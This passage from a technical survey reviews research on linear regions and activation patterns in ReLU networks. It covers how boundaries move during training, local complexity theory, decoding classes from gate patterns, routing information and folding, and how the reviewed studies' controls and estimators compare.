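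The shell also complicates the first test. A straight line between two activations passes closer to the origin than its ends are, and the wider the angle between them, the closer it gets. For two activations of equal length at right angles, the midpoint's distance from the origin is 71 percent of that length. Images of different classes probably have activations at wider angles, so the lines between them may run deeper into the shell. Some of the extra density could come from this geometry rather than from the borders between classes. The untrained network has no shell, so comparing against it would not reveal the problem.

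Black and colleagues also tried a curved path that stays at a roughly constant distance from the origin, which avoids this difficulty. They found more boundaries in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changes often, but describe the trend as relatively weak. In later layers the peak flattened, although the difference between same-class and different-class pairs was largest there.

The untrained network is also a weak control because, in the scaling experiment, its activations converged on the same output whatever the input. The cause may be its batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activation using averages over the data. A network that barely distinguishes its inputs could hardly show a difference between classes. The same network trained on shuffled labels would be a better control, since it would keep the effects of training but remove the link between boundaries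 and the real classes.

### How boundaries move during training

A single snapshot of a trained network cannot show whether its boundaries moved to their current positions during training. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked boundaries throughout training in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. Grokking is a network's sudden improvement on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They also describe delayed robustness, in which a network learns late in training to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

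One way to estimate the density of boundaries around an image is to place 50 test points close to it, two on each of 25 random perpendicular axes, on opposite sides of the image, and count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others. The count is approximate because later layers distort the small neighbourhood, but it followed the same trend as an exact count of regions in a network trained on MNIST.

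The density of boundaries around data points typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted the training data, and then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 training steps, around the time the network started to resist adversarial examples. Density also fell around random points in the input space, so the boundaries had not just moved a little way from the images.

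Exact maps of two-dimensional slices showed that many region boundaries had moved close to the border between classes by late in training. For one network, Humayun and colleagues counted the regions in four windows of equal area. The two windows at the class border contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018, so the windows at the border had about 3.2 times as many on average. The difference in the number of boundaries may be smaller, because the number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of lines when the lines cross freely. In that case, 3.2 times as many regions would mean about 1.8 times as many boundaries.

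The labels influence this movement. The final phase came sooner when Humayun and colleagues added correctly labelled training images, and later when they added images with random labels, presumably because the network needed bends around individual images to memorise them. *On polytopes* explains the sequence through curvature, for which boundary density is a rough proxy. A network first bends its function around each training point, then forms a plateau for each class, with bends remaining only at the plateaus' edges. On this account, the boundaries gather at the class border because the function bends most sharply there, and the network need not make any separate use of the gates.

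Networks with smooth activation functions fit this explanation. Humayun and colleagues counted sign changes in the pre-activations of networks with GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, and found similar dynamics. A GELU network has no exact linear regions, so sharp edges can't drive the process.

The effect depends on how the network is built, despite the word "always" in the title. Most of the experiments left out batch normalisation, which nearly all high-performing networks used at the time. Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's average pre-activation, which tends to put the unit's boundary in the middle of the data. With it added to a convolutional network, the boundaries moved away from the data less, and the delayed robustness did not appear. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation, trained on the much larger ImageNet, the density around test images kept rising. Black and colleagues' version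 of InceptionV1 also has batch normalisation, which may be one reason they found such a small difference between classes.

It is also uncertain whether the movement of boundaries causes the robustness. Humayun and colleagues report that the final fall in density always came before the delayed improvement, but both could follow from the function becoming flatter around the data. Adding batch normalisation is an intervention, but it changes much else about training besides where the boundaries lie. Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why the boundaries first gather around the training data and later leave it.

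Some plots appear to show the opposite pattern. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) plots the boundaries of nine networks before and after training, and describes an apparent repulsion between the class border and the boundaries of hidden units. The class border can bend only where it meets another boundary, so repulsion would keep it simple. The two findings may be compatible, because boundaries that run alongside the class border can be dense near it without crossing it, and the same plots show units with nested, roughly parallel boundaries. The evidence for repulsion is only visual, and these networks may not have trained long enough to reach the late phase.

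### A theory of boundary density

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, gave boundary density a mathematical definition and proved a link to the steepness of the network's function. They add a little random noise to every bias, so that each boundary shifts slightly, and calculate how much boundary one should expect near an input. The average over the data is the network's local complexity. For a network with a single output, it is approximately

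the sum over all units of the average of ‖∇z‖ × ρ(z) × a.

Here ‖∇z‖ is the steepness of the unit's pre-activation z, and ρ is the bell curve of the noise. The factor a is 1 if a path of open gates leads from the unit to the output, and 0 otherwise. A boundary passes through an input if the noise cancels z, which is more likely when z is near zero. When z is steeper, a wider range of noise values puts a boundary in a small neighbourhood of the input. The factor a leaves out boundaries that have no effect on the output, like that of h₁ in the three-unit network where the last unit is off, but it does not distinguish strong effects from weak ones.

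By their main inequality, the average steepness of the output around the data is at most local complexity times a constant, apart from correction terms. The constant grows with the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify a change. A network with few boundaries near its data should therefore be nearly flat there, which would make it harder to attack with small changes to the input. In an experiment modelled on those of Humayun and colleagues, using 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and average steepness both fell late in training while robustness rose.

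However, the inequality is often loose. A function can be steep but linear around the data, with all its boundaries far away. The theorem holds in this case only because its constants become too small, or its corrections too large, for the upper bound to be useful. Patel and Montúfar also found that steepness and local complexity can change in more complicated ways during training, because the amplification factor changes too.

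Local complexity also depends on the scale of the weights, because the noise has a fixed size. Halving a unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the function and every boundary unchanged, but the same noise moves the unit's boundary twice as far. A fall in local complexity could therefore come partly from shrinking weights. The count by Humayun and colleagues depends only on actual gates, so this rescaling does not change it. The late fall they observed must therefore involve real changes in where the boundaries are.

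Theory partly explains the fall. Patel and Montúfar proved that small weights limit local complexity, and found that it was usually lower in networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay sometimes made boundaries move away from the data sooner and sometimes later. Patel and Montúfar say that fully explaining the training dynamics is an open problem.

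### From neighbouring regions to classes

If boundaries concentrate at the class border, the arrangement of regions might reveal the classes without the labels. Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* with two toy datasets in the plane, one of two concentric circles and the other of two interlocking crescents. They trained a small network on each until it classified every point correctly. They then built a graph with one node for each region and joined two nodes if their activation patterns differed in a single gate.

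They divided the graph in two using its Fiedler vector, which assigns each node a number so that connected nodes tend to have similar numbers. Separating the nodes with positive numbers from those with negative numbers cuts relatively few connections. They compared the two halves with the true classes, using only regions that contained training data. The split put 19.05 percent of these regions in the wrong class for the circles and 10 percent for the crescents. When they weighted each region by one plus the number of training points inside it, the errors fell to zero on both datasets.

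The weights contain the positions of the data, though not the labels. In both datasets, empty space separates the two classes, and standard clustering methods can divide such points correctly from their distances alone. The perfect result may therefore come more from the data than from the partition. The unweighted graph is a better test of the partition alone, but it only partly succeeded. That test was also tiny, since the reported errors for the circles match four mistakes among 21 regions. Bosca and colleagues did not try the weighted method on an untrained network, which would show whether the partition has to be learned.

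In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) count connected areas in which the network predicts the same class, which they distinguish from linear regions. For three types of network trained on CIFAR-10 with various settings, they found a correlation of 0.98 within each type, and 0.93 overall, between this count and the gap between training and test error. An area of constant class usually contains many linear regions, and a linear region can belong to two such areas if a class border runs through it. The two counts also differ in scale. In a trained ResNet18, the line between two training images passed through about three areas of constant class, while a line through Hanin and Rolnick's network of 96 units crossed roughly 96 linear regions.

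## Reading classes and meanings from activation patterns alone

Bosca and colleagues could list every region of their toy networks, but this is impossible for a network that classifies photographs. A decoding test needs only the regions that contain data. The researcher runs each input through the network, records which gates are open, discards the magnitudes, and tries to recover the input's class or meaning from the resulting string of zeros and ones.

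For the last step, most studies of image classifiers use k-nearest neighbours. This method stores the activation patterns of the training inputs, finds the k patterns closest to a new input's pattern in Hamming distance, and predicts the most common class among them. It needs the training labels, but it has no weights to train, so it cannot learn a complicated rule of its own.

### Submasks and hash codes

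Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, viewed a network as many overlapping subnetworks, each with its own activation pattern, or submask, and proposed that similar subnetworks respond to similar inputs. They tested this using patterns from the last hidden layer only. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier on these patterns misclassified 158 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 161 for the network itself.

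Most of the other tests used maxout networks. In these, units are arranged in small groups and each group passes on only its largest value, so the pattern records which unit in each group had the largest value instead of which units are on. The table shows error rates in percent. For ImageNet, an error means that the correct class was not among the top five guesses.

| Task | Network's own output | Neighbours on activations | Neighbours on patterns |
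|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.61 | not reported | 1.58 |
| MNIST, maxout | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.94 | 9.63 | 11.36 |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.49 | 37.54 | 43.63 |
| ImageNet, weaker network | 19.2 | not reported | 29.2 |
| ImageNet, stronger network | 13.5 | not reported | 20.4 |

Discarding the magnitudes barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, but lowers it by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100. Srivastava and colleagues report smaller drops for the last two, 1.25 and 2.26 points, because they compare the patterns with the values before each group's maximum is taken. The next layer never receives those values. On ImageNet, the patterns are clearly less accurate than the networks they come from, though the gap is smaller for the more accurate network.

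The patterns also settled early in training. In the first few passes through the training data, a unit's gate changed from one pass to the next for up to 20 percent of the examples on average. That share soon fell below 5 percent, so most later training adjusted the weights while the subnetwork used for each example stayed fairly stable.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, compared activation patterns to hash codes, the short codes that computers use to look up stored items. A good code of this kind should be different for each item and similar for similar items. To test the first property, they measured occupancy, the number of regions containing data divided by the number of data points. It was close to 1 in nearly all their trained networks, meaning that almost every region with data held a single training example. Occupancy was low only in very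 small networks. A layer of three units, for example, has at most eight patterns for the 60,000 MNIST training images.

For the second property, He and colleagues decoded each input's class from its activation pattern. On five types of convolutional network trained on MNIST, nearest neighbours did this with 98.6 to 99.5 percent accuracy. They also used K-means to sort the patterns into ten groups without labels, then used labels only to name the groups. This gave over 98 percent accuracy for four of the networks but 70 percent for the fifth. For plain networks with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours reached only about 50 percent, but the networks themselves did little better.

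When nearly every training image has its own region, a new image rarely shares a region with any of them, so exact matches are of little use for predicting its class. The decoder succeeds because images of the same class fall in regions with similar activation patterns, so the class information is in the arrangement of many regions.

A comparison of layers supports this. In the CIFAR-10 networks with 40 units per layer, the first layer gave almost every image its own pattern, but the class was hard to decode from these patterns. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and the class was easier to decode. Decoding the class from the last layer's pattern alone worked about as well as using the whole network's pattern.

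Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, repeated the test on 540 image classifiers, including vision transformers and networks with smooth activation functions. Smooth functions have no gate in the strict sense, so they recorded whether each unit's value was positive. In wide, deep networks, nearest-neighbour classification on the last hidden layer's signs came within 3 percentage points of the network's own accuracy. The gap was large in narrow or shallow networks. It can vary even among large networks, as it did for three trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers: 81.7 percent for the network against 80.8 for its signs, 82.6 against 78.0, and 83.0 against 82.5.

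Another of their tests measures agreement on individual images, which equal accuracy between the decoder and the network does not guarantee. They kept the network's output weights and replaced each value in the last hidden layer with the unit's average over values of the same sign. For a ReLU, this is zero if the gate is closed and the unit's average positive activation if it is open. In SVHN networks with one hidden layer, the prediction stayed the same for fewer than 35 percent of the test images, however wide the layer. With at least six layers and 64 units per layer, it stayed the same for over 90 percent.

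Göring and colleagues explain the effect of width through averaging. If the signs of d units each slightly favour the predicted class, their combined effect grows in proportion to d. The deviations of the magnitudes from their averages are nearly independent, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only in proportion to √d. Depth matters because the signs in a single hidden layer do not favour the right class consistently enough for this averaging to help.

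### How much random gates reveal

A network does not need training for its activation patterns to reflect similarity. Take two inputs at an angle θ to each other, and a unit with random weights and no bias. The unit's boundary is a hyperplane through the origin, which cuts the plane containing the two inputs along a line. If every weight direction is equally likely, so is every direction of this line. The unit's gate differs between the two inputs exactly when the line passes between them, so

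expected share of differing gates = θ / π.

Inputs at 60 degrees differ in a third of their gates on average, and inputs at right angles differ in half. With 1,000 random gates, the share that differ is typically within 1.5 percentage points of the expected value, or less than 3 degrees of error in the angle. The nearest neighbours by Hamming distance are therefore roughly the nearest neighbours by angle among the raw inputs. Göring and colleagues use the same relation between angle and differing gates to shorten long patterns while preserving their similarities.

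For some datasets, that is already enough to find the class. Nearest neighbours on the raw pixels of MNIST classify about 97 percent of test digits correctly, so a wide layer of random gates should come close to that. Most of the 98.4 percent accuracy that Srivastava and colleagues obtained from a trained ReLU network therefore needs no learning. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on raw pixels are right less than 40 percent of the time, so the 88.6 percent accuracy from maxout patterns is much stronger evidence that training has organised the patterns by class. The 50 percent from He and colleagues' plain networks is weaker evidence, because it is closer to the raw-pixel accuracy.

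Further random layers blur the similarities. After a wide random ReLU layer without biases, an angle of θ between two inputs becomes an angle θ′ between their activations, where

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Suppose two inputs are separated by an angle of 60 degrees, and another two by 90 degrees. In the first layer, the first pair's activation patterns differ in 33 percent of gates and the second pair's in 50 percent. By the third layer, these shares are 26 and 34 percent. The more similar inputs still have the more similar patterns, but the gap between the two shares is less than half as large.

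This fits what Srivastava and colleagues saw in untrained networks. They plotted the patterns with t-SNE, a method that draws similar items close together on a flat map. The last hidden layer's patterns formed ten clear clusters, one for each digit, in a trained network but showed no structure in an untrained one. The untrained network's first layer did show some structure.

Without biases, an input and its double lie on the same side of every gate's boundary, so the gates cannot distinguish them. Biases make this possible by giving the gates different offsets, and many such gates together locate a value to within a narrow interval, as the breakpoints in the sine example did. Black and colleagues similarly point out that each activation pattern in a real network imposes so many inequalities that it confines the activation to a small part of the space. With enough gates at different offsets,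 the pattern still gives the magnitudes approximately, as if they had been rounded.

Unique patterns don't require training either. He and colleagues found that an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own region. In trained networks, random points often shared regions while real images rarely did, and they conclude that the trained partition is finer around the data. But they drew the random points from a ball of radius 1, which they treated as comparable in scale to the images. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length of about 9. The random points were therefore much closer together than the images, which may be why so many of them shared a region.

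### Clusters of patterns in GPT-2 small

Decoding a known class requires labels, but Black and colleagues looked for meaning without deciding in advance what to look for. They ran text through GPT-2 small, an early language model, and recorded the gates of its feedforward units from a chosen layer to the last one. GPT-2 uses GELU units, so an open gate here means only that the pre-activation is positive. They grouped the patterns by Hamming distance using HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and can leave other points unassigned.

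Each item in a cluster was one token, a word or part of a word, in its context. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https". Clusters in later layers contained decimal points in numbers, references to figures and tables, words before commas, expressions for time spans, and different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues also clustered the full activations in GPT-2 small and InceptionV1. These clusters included DNA sequences and emotional states in the language model, and specific kinds of animal in the image classifier. The InceptionV1 clusters used the magnitudes of the activations, so they don't show what information the gates carry on their own.

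Black and colleagues had predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. To check this, they found 64 directions in the activations of one layer of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of a few directions with no negative amounts. They looked at which pattern clusters contained the tokens most closely aligned with each direction. Most of the directions, like the clusters, had a single meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. The clusters were therefore no clear improvement on directions, and Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

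Black and colleagues judged the meaning of the clusters by eye, from samples of the text or images in each. People can usually find something in common among a few examples, and nobody measured how often independent readers would agree. They also did not cluster the patterns of an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this risk in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, particularly for the larger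 models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

Features from random models, however, tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and did not become more abstract in later layers as features from trained models did. A cluster of decimal points could therefore appear in a network that had learned nothing. A cluster of different terms for groups of patients is harder to explain this way, unless the random network keeps the trained model's word vectors, which are already similar for related words.

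### Which studies ran the controls

Two controls matter here in addition to an untrained network and shuffled or random labels. Running the same decoder on the raw inputs shows what it can recover without the network, and running it on the full activations shows how much information is lost by discarding magnitudes. Shuffled labels are also essential when researchers measure the information in bits, because regions that each contain a single example determine any labelling perfectly, even a random one.

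Among recent work, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, come closest to the full set. They studied the residual stream of language models, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and recorded only whether each number was positive. Decoding these signs is the same problem as decoding gates, although the signs are not gates, since nothing switches off when a number turns negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they chose up to 50 tokens and looked for numbers in the list whose sign separated these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

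A score of 1 means perfect separation. In four trained models, the best entry for each concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average. For random sets of tokens, the best entry usually stayed below about 0.65. It was above 0.5 because it was the best of thousands of entries in each model. With a threshold of 0.75, nearly all the concepts were detectable in the trained models. In untrained versions of three of the models, 0, 0 and 11 of the 175 concepts were detectable.

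The untrained control is a weaker test here than it is for images. An untrained language model assigns each token a random vector, so the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have no similarity for the signs to preserve. Nalagatla and colleagues also found that the signs of the trained word vectors, before any layer has processed them, were enough to detect nearly all the concepts, so the later layers may only be passing on what the word vectors contain. A model with trained word vectors and random layers, one of the variants in Heap and colleagues' study, would be a better control.

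On a test for toxic text, a simple vote over the signs of the activations ranked a toxic passage above a harmless one 90 to 93 percent of the time at its best layer. A linear probe on the full activations did so 91 to 95 percent of the time.

| Study | Untrained network | Raw inputs | Full activations | Shuffled or random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | plots only | no | yes | no |
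| He and colleagues | yes | no | no | up to 30% of training labels |
| Black and colleagues | not for clusters | no | yes | no |
| Göring and colleagues | no | no | distance to class averages only | no |
| Nalagatla and colleagues | yes | word vectors | yes | random sets of tokens |

None of the image studies ran the same decoder on raw pixels, the easiest of the four controls. He and colleagues report that class accuracy was poor in untrained networks, and attribute this to the fact that neighbouring regions can give completely different outputs. That cannot be the reason, because the decoder never uses the outputs, which in any case change continuously from one region to the next. A likelier cause is that the networks had only 40 to 60 hidden units. Estimating a 60-degree angle between two inputs from 50 random gates gives a typical error of about 12 degrees. A wide untrained layer could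 do much better. When He and colleagues gave 10 to 30 percent of the training images random labels, decoding became somewhat worse, but they did not train a network on fully shuffled labels.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses activation patterns to detect inputs unlike the training data. It groups inputs with similar patterns and encloses each group in a box. A box can include regions that none of the grouped inputs occupy. For example, if their patterns differ in only two gates and three of the four combinations occur, the box may also include the region for the fourth. The sides of a box are numerical limits, so the method uses magnitudes as well as gates. Its success at detecting anomalies therefore would not show what the gates contribute.

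Across Göring and colleagues' SVHN networks, test accuracy was higher when the nearest patterns to a training image more often came from its own class (a rank correlation of 0.83). They then tried to disrupt this arrangement during training by adding a penalty that pushed apart the patterns of images in the same class. One network trained this way still learned 97 percent of its training images, but its accuracy on new images fell to about 40 percent, and only 34 percent of an image's five nearest neighbours shared its class. This experiment goes further than decoding because the researchers changed the patterns and saw performance change. However, it does not isolate the effect of the gates, because two inputs with no open ReLU gates in common also have activation vectors at right angles, so the penalty pushes the activations apart along with the patterns.

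## Measuring how much label information a region carries

A decoder's accuracy in recovering the class depends on the decoder as well as on the activation pattern. Mutual information does not require choosing a decoder, because it measures how much knowing the region reduces uncertainty about the label.

The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of inputs with label y. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten have an entropy of 3.32 bits. The mutual information between the label and the region, I(Y; R), is H(Y) minus the average entropy that remains within a region. This is the routing information. It is zero if every region contains the same mix of labels, and equals H(Y) if every region contains only one label. If there are two equally common labels and two equally likely regions, each with a different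 label for three quarters of its inputs, the remaining entropy is 0.81 bits and the routing information is 0.19 bits.

### What the activations keep and lose

In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, Mylius-Kroken, Wetzer and colleagues relate the routing information to the label information in a layer's activations. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let R be the region defined by all the gates up to and including that layer. Then

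I(Y; h) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; h | R) − I(Y; R | h).

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the right, the within-region information, is what the activations add if you already know the region. The last term, the routing loss, is what the region would add if you already knew the activations. The equation holds exactly because learning the region and then the activations gives the same total information as learning them in the opposite order.

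Later layers receive only the activations, so they cannot recover the routing loss. A probe that reads every gate can.

In this example, the input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first layer has two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second layer has one unit that adds their activations to give |x|, which is 1 or 2. The first-layer gates show whether x is positive or negative, and the second-layer gate is always open, so there are two regions. The table shows the four quantities at the second layer, in bits, for three labels.

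| Label | Routing information | Within-region information | Routing loss | Information in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether x is positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the size of x exceeds 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether x is −2 or 1, not −1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the label is the sign of x, the region determines it but the activation carries no information about it, so no later layer can use it. If the label is whether |x| exceeds 1.5, the activation determines it and the region carries no information about it. For the third label, neither the region nor the activation is informative alone, but together they determine the label, so the routing loss isn't simply a share of the routing information.

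Routing information cannot decrease with depth, because the region at a deeper layer is defined by all the earlier gates as well as the new ones. The information in the activations cannot increase, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. The routing loss is zero at the first layer, where the activations determine the region, so any loss builds up in later layers.

### Folding

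The second layer of the example folds the number line at zero, so −2 and 2 produce the same activation. Mylius-Kroken and colleagues proved that all routing loss comes from such overlaps. The loss is positive exactly when two regions share activations with nonzero probability and have different mixes of labels at those activations. A fold that brings together inputs with the same label loses no label information.

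Beshkov (2026), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network can give different inputs the same activations in only two ways. The inputs can be in different regions whose activations overlap, or in the same region if its matrix has too low a rank to keep them apart. Only the second is possible in a network with a single hidden layer.

The exclusive-or problem shows the difference. The points (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one class, and (0,1) and (1,0) to the other. One of Beshkov's networks has a single layer of two units. Both are off at (0,0) and (1,1), so these points are in the same region. Another, with layers of four and two units, puts each point in its own region and then maps (0,0) and (1,1) to the same activations. In both networks the activations determine the class, so there is no routing loss for it.

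If the label is instead the first coordinate, the second network's gates determine it completely, but its activations carry only half a bit of information about it, because they are the same for (0,0) and (1,1). Every later layer therefore computes the same output for these two inputs, even though their gates differ. In the first network, the gates carry only half a bit about this label. Two networks that solve the same task can therefore have different amounts of routing information about the same label.

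Beshkov also trained networks with four hidden layers of 25 units to separate nested circles or spheres whose classes alternate from the inside out. Training increased the number of overlaps, but the increase was statistically significant only for the spheres. In the network that Beshkov plotted layer by layer, overlaps appeared only in the last layer. This is probably because a region of a two-dimensional input produces a flat piece of at most two dimensions, and two such pieces usually don't intersect in a space with many more dimensions. Overlaps should be most common where a network narrows.

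In wide layers, the exact routing loss may be close to zero, and the activations may determine the region in principle. Later layers may still be unable to use the region, since they might have to respond to tiny differences between activations. Earlier measurements based on distances suggested that the first layers of a network quickly merge separate parts of a dataset. When Beshkov counted only exact overlaps, the merging was much more gradual, so the first layers seem to bring points close together without making them identical. Beshkov's method can miss overlaps because it ignores regions without data, and it can find overlaps that real data never produce because it treats every point in the remaining regions as a possible input.

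A narrow ReLU network has to fold space to solve some tasks. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, consider two interlocked rings, each of which is one class. The network can bend and stretch the rings, but they stay linked unless they pass through each other. The linear final layer cannot separate linked rings, so the network has to fold the space. A wider network can unlink them without folding, because any two rings can be separated in four dimensions.

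#### A measure of folding based on gates

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, introduced a folding measure that uses only the gates. It follows a straight path between two inputs and records the activation patterns π₁, π₂, …, πₙ along the way. With d for the Hamming distance, the measure is

χ = 1 − maxᵢ d(π₁, πᵢ) / Σᵢ d(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁).

The denominator counts all the switches on the path, and the numerator is the largest number of gates that differ from their starting state at any one point. If no gate switches back, the two are equal and χ is zero. χ is always zero for a network with one hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each gate's flat boundary at most once.

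The earlier network has units ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and a third unit with pre-activation |x| − 0.5. Its gates switch four times in total along the path from −1 to 1, but at most three gates differ from their starting states at once, so χ is 1/4.

χ does not measure routing loss. If the third unit computes |x| + 1 instead, its gate is always open and χ is zero, even though the inputs −1 and 1 still give it the same activation. Conversely, if the original network has an extra second-layer unit that computes x + 5, no two inputs on the path share all their activations, but χ is still 1/4.

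On MNIST, Lewandowski and colleagues tested networks with 60 hidden units in total, arranged in two to ten layers. Deeper networks folded more (correlation 0.987), but this result comes from at most six network shapes and only the best-performing random seed. Networks that trained poorly folded less. In networks with 600 hidden units, 97 to 99 percent of paths had some folding, compared with 35 to 44 percent in networks of the same depths with 60 units. Much of this increase may come only from having more gates, since one gate that switches back is enough to make χ positive.

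Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks*, found that folding increased along with accuracy as a network trained on CIFAR-100. In networks with almost no training error, paths between images of the same class folded more than paths between images of different classes. They conjecture that such networks fold each class into a more compact shape. If the folds mainly bring together images of the same class, they lose little class information.

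Neither study used shuffled labels, so the increase might come from training in general rather than from learning the classes. *A Graph-Theoretical View of Space Folding via the Motzkin–Straus Framework* links the measure to a quadratic objective that could serve as a training penalty. Researchers could use this penalty to change the amount of folding and see whether performance changes.

### Estimating the information by counting

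Label information in continuous activations is hard to estimate. One common method sorts each activation into bins, but the estimate can change with the number of bins. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, point out that information plane analysis depends strongly on the choice of estimator, especially for deterministic networks. Regions are already discrete, so measuring routing information doesn't require binning.

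Mylius-Kroken and colleagues run N inputs from outside the training set through the network, group the inputs with identical patterns, and count the labels in each group. If n(y, r) inputs with label y fall in region r, and n(y) and n(r) are the totals for the label and the region, the estimate is

Î = Σ (n(y, r) / N) log₂ [N n(y, r) / (n(y) n(r))].

A region with three cats and one dog leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. A region with a single image leaves none, so if every input has its own region, the estimate of label information equals the label entropy.

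The estimate can be too high well before that point. Suppose coin tosses assign one of two labels to each input, so that the true routing information is zero. With two inputs per region, half the regions will contain two identical labels by chance, and the estimate will be about 0.5 bits. With ten inputs per region, the error is only about 0.07 bits. The occupancy, which is the number of regions with data divided by the number of data points, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Because the error grows with occupancy, Mylius-Kroken and colleagues report the occupancy with every estimate.

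Occupancy rises quickly with width. In one experiment, networks with three hidden layers were trained on MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. With 7, 15, 25 and 50 units per layer, the occupancy on 10,000 test images was 0.122, 0.743, 0.954 and 0.998. More data would not necessarily lower the occupancy of the widest network. It has 150 units and ten inputs, so Hanin and Rolnick's estimate gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ regions in the whole input space, although real images occupy only some of them.

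Statistical corrections do not solve the problem. Where occupancy was above 0.9, one standard correction produced an average estimate of −2.5 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Three others left the average within 0.07 bits of the label entropy. Repeating the training does not reveal the bias either, because the estimates varied less between runs at high occupancy, where they are most biased, than at low occupancy.

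#### Comparison with other estimators

Mylius-Kroken and colleagues compared the count with three established estimators on 75 small networks. Thirty of these classified points in the plane into seven classes (two crescents, two concentric circles and three round clusters), 30 classified breast tumours from 30 measurements, and 15 classified the reduced MNIST images. At the last hidden layer, the count had a correlation of 0.91 with the binning estimate, 0.92 with the k-means estimate and 0.89 with the nearest-neighbour estimate.

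These correlations combine datasets with label entropies of 2.64, 0.95 and 3.32 bits, so they partly reflect differences between the datasets. For the 15 MNIST networks alone, they are 0.69, 0.72 and 0.76. With 30 bins per unit instead of 8, the correlation with the bias-corrected binning estimate became −0.89. The other estimators measure information in the activations, which may differ from the routing information. The comparison shows that the count gives reasonable values when occupancy is low, but it cannot rule out a bias that all the methods share.

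The layer-by-layer estimates are more informative about what gates contribute. In the MNIST networks with 5 or 7 units per layer, the routing estimate at the first layer was about 0.95 bits, while the nearest-neighbour estimate for the activations was about 2.7 bits. Because there is no routing loss at the first layer, the difference of roughly 1.8 bits is within-region information, which comes from how large the activations are and not from which gates are open. The first layer's gates therefore hold only about a third of its class information in these narrow networks.

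By the third layer, the routing estimate had risen to about 2.0 bits and the difference had shrunk to 0.65. Routing information cannot fall with depth, so the rise alone is not evidence about training, though its size might be. For the points in the plane, the routing estimate overtook the activation estimate by the fifth layer. If both estimates are accurate, the routing loss there exceeds the within-region information. But the nearest-neighbour method tends to overestimate information in low-dimensional activations, and nobody has measured the two terms separately.

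### Merging regions with similar matrices

When nearly every input has its own region, one remedy is to treat similar regions as one. Mylius-Kroken and colleagues merge two regions if they have the same open gates in the layer under study and their matrices, A and A′, satisfy

‖A − A′‖ / [½(‖A‖ + ‖A′‖)] ≤ ε.

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A, and ε is the tolerance. The ratio is 0 for identical matrices and 2 for opposite ones. For two matrices of equal norm, a tolerance of 0.3 allows an angle of up to about 17 degrees between them. Merged regions serve here only as larger groups in which to count labels, though they can also be used to build a simpler surrogate model.

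Merging discards distinctions, so it can only lower the estimate. It has no effect at the first layer, where two different regions never have the same open gates. Merging also differs from folding. In the |x| example, the two regions produce the same activations, but their matrices, −1 and 1, are as far apart as the ratio allows. The test also ignores the constant vectors of the affine maps, so merged regions can have different outputs even though their matrices are similar.

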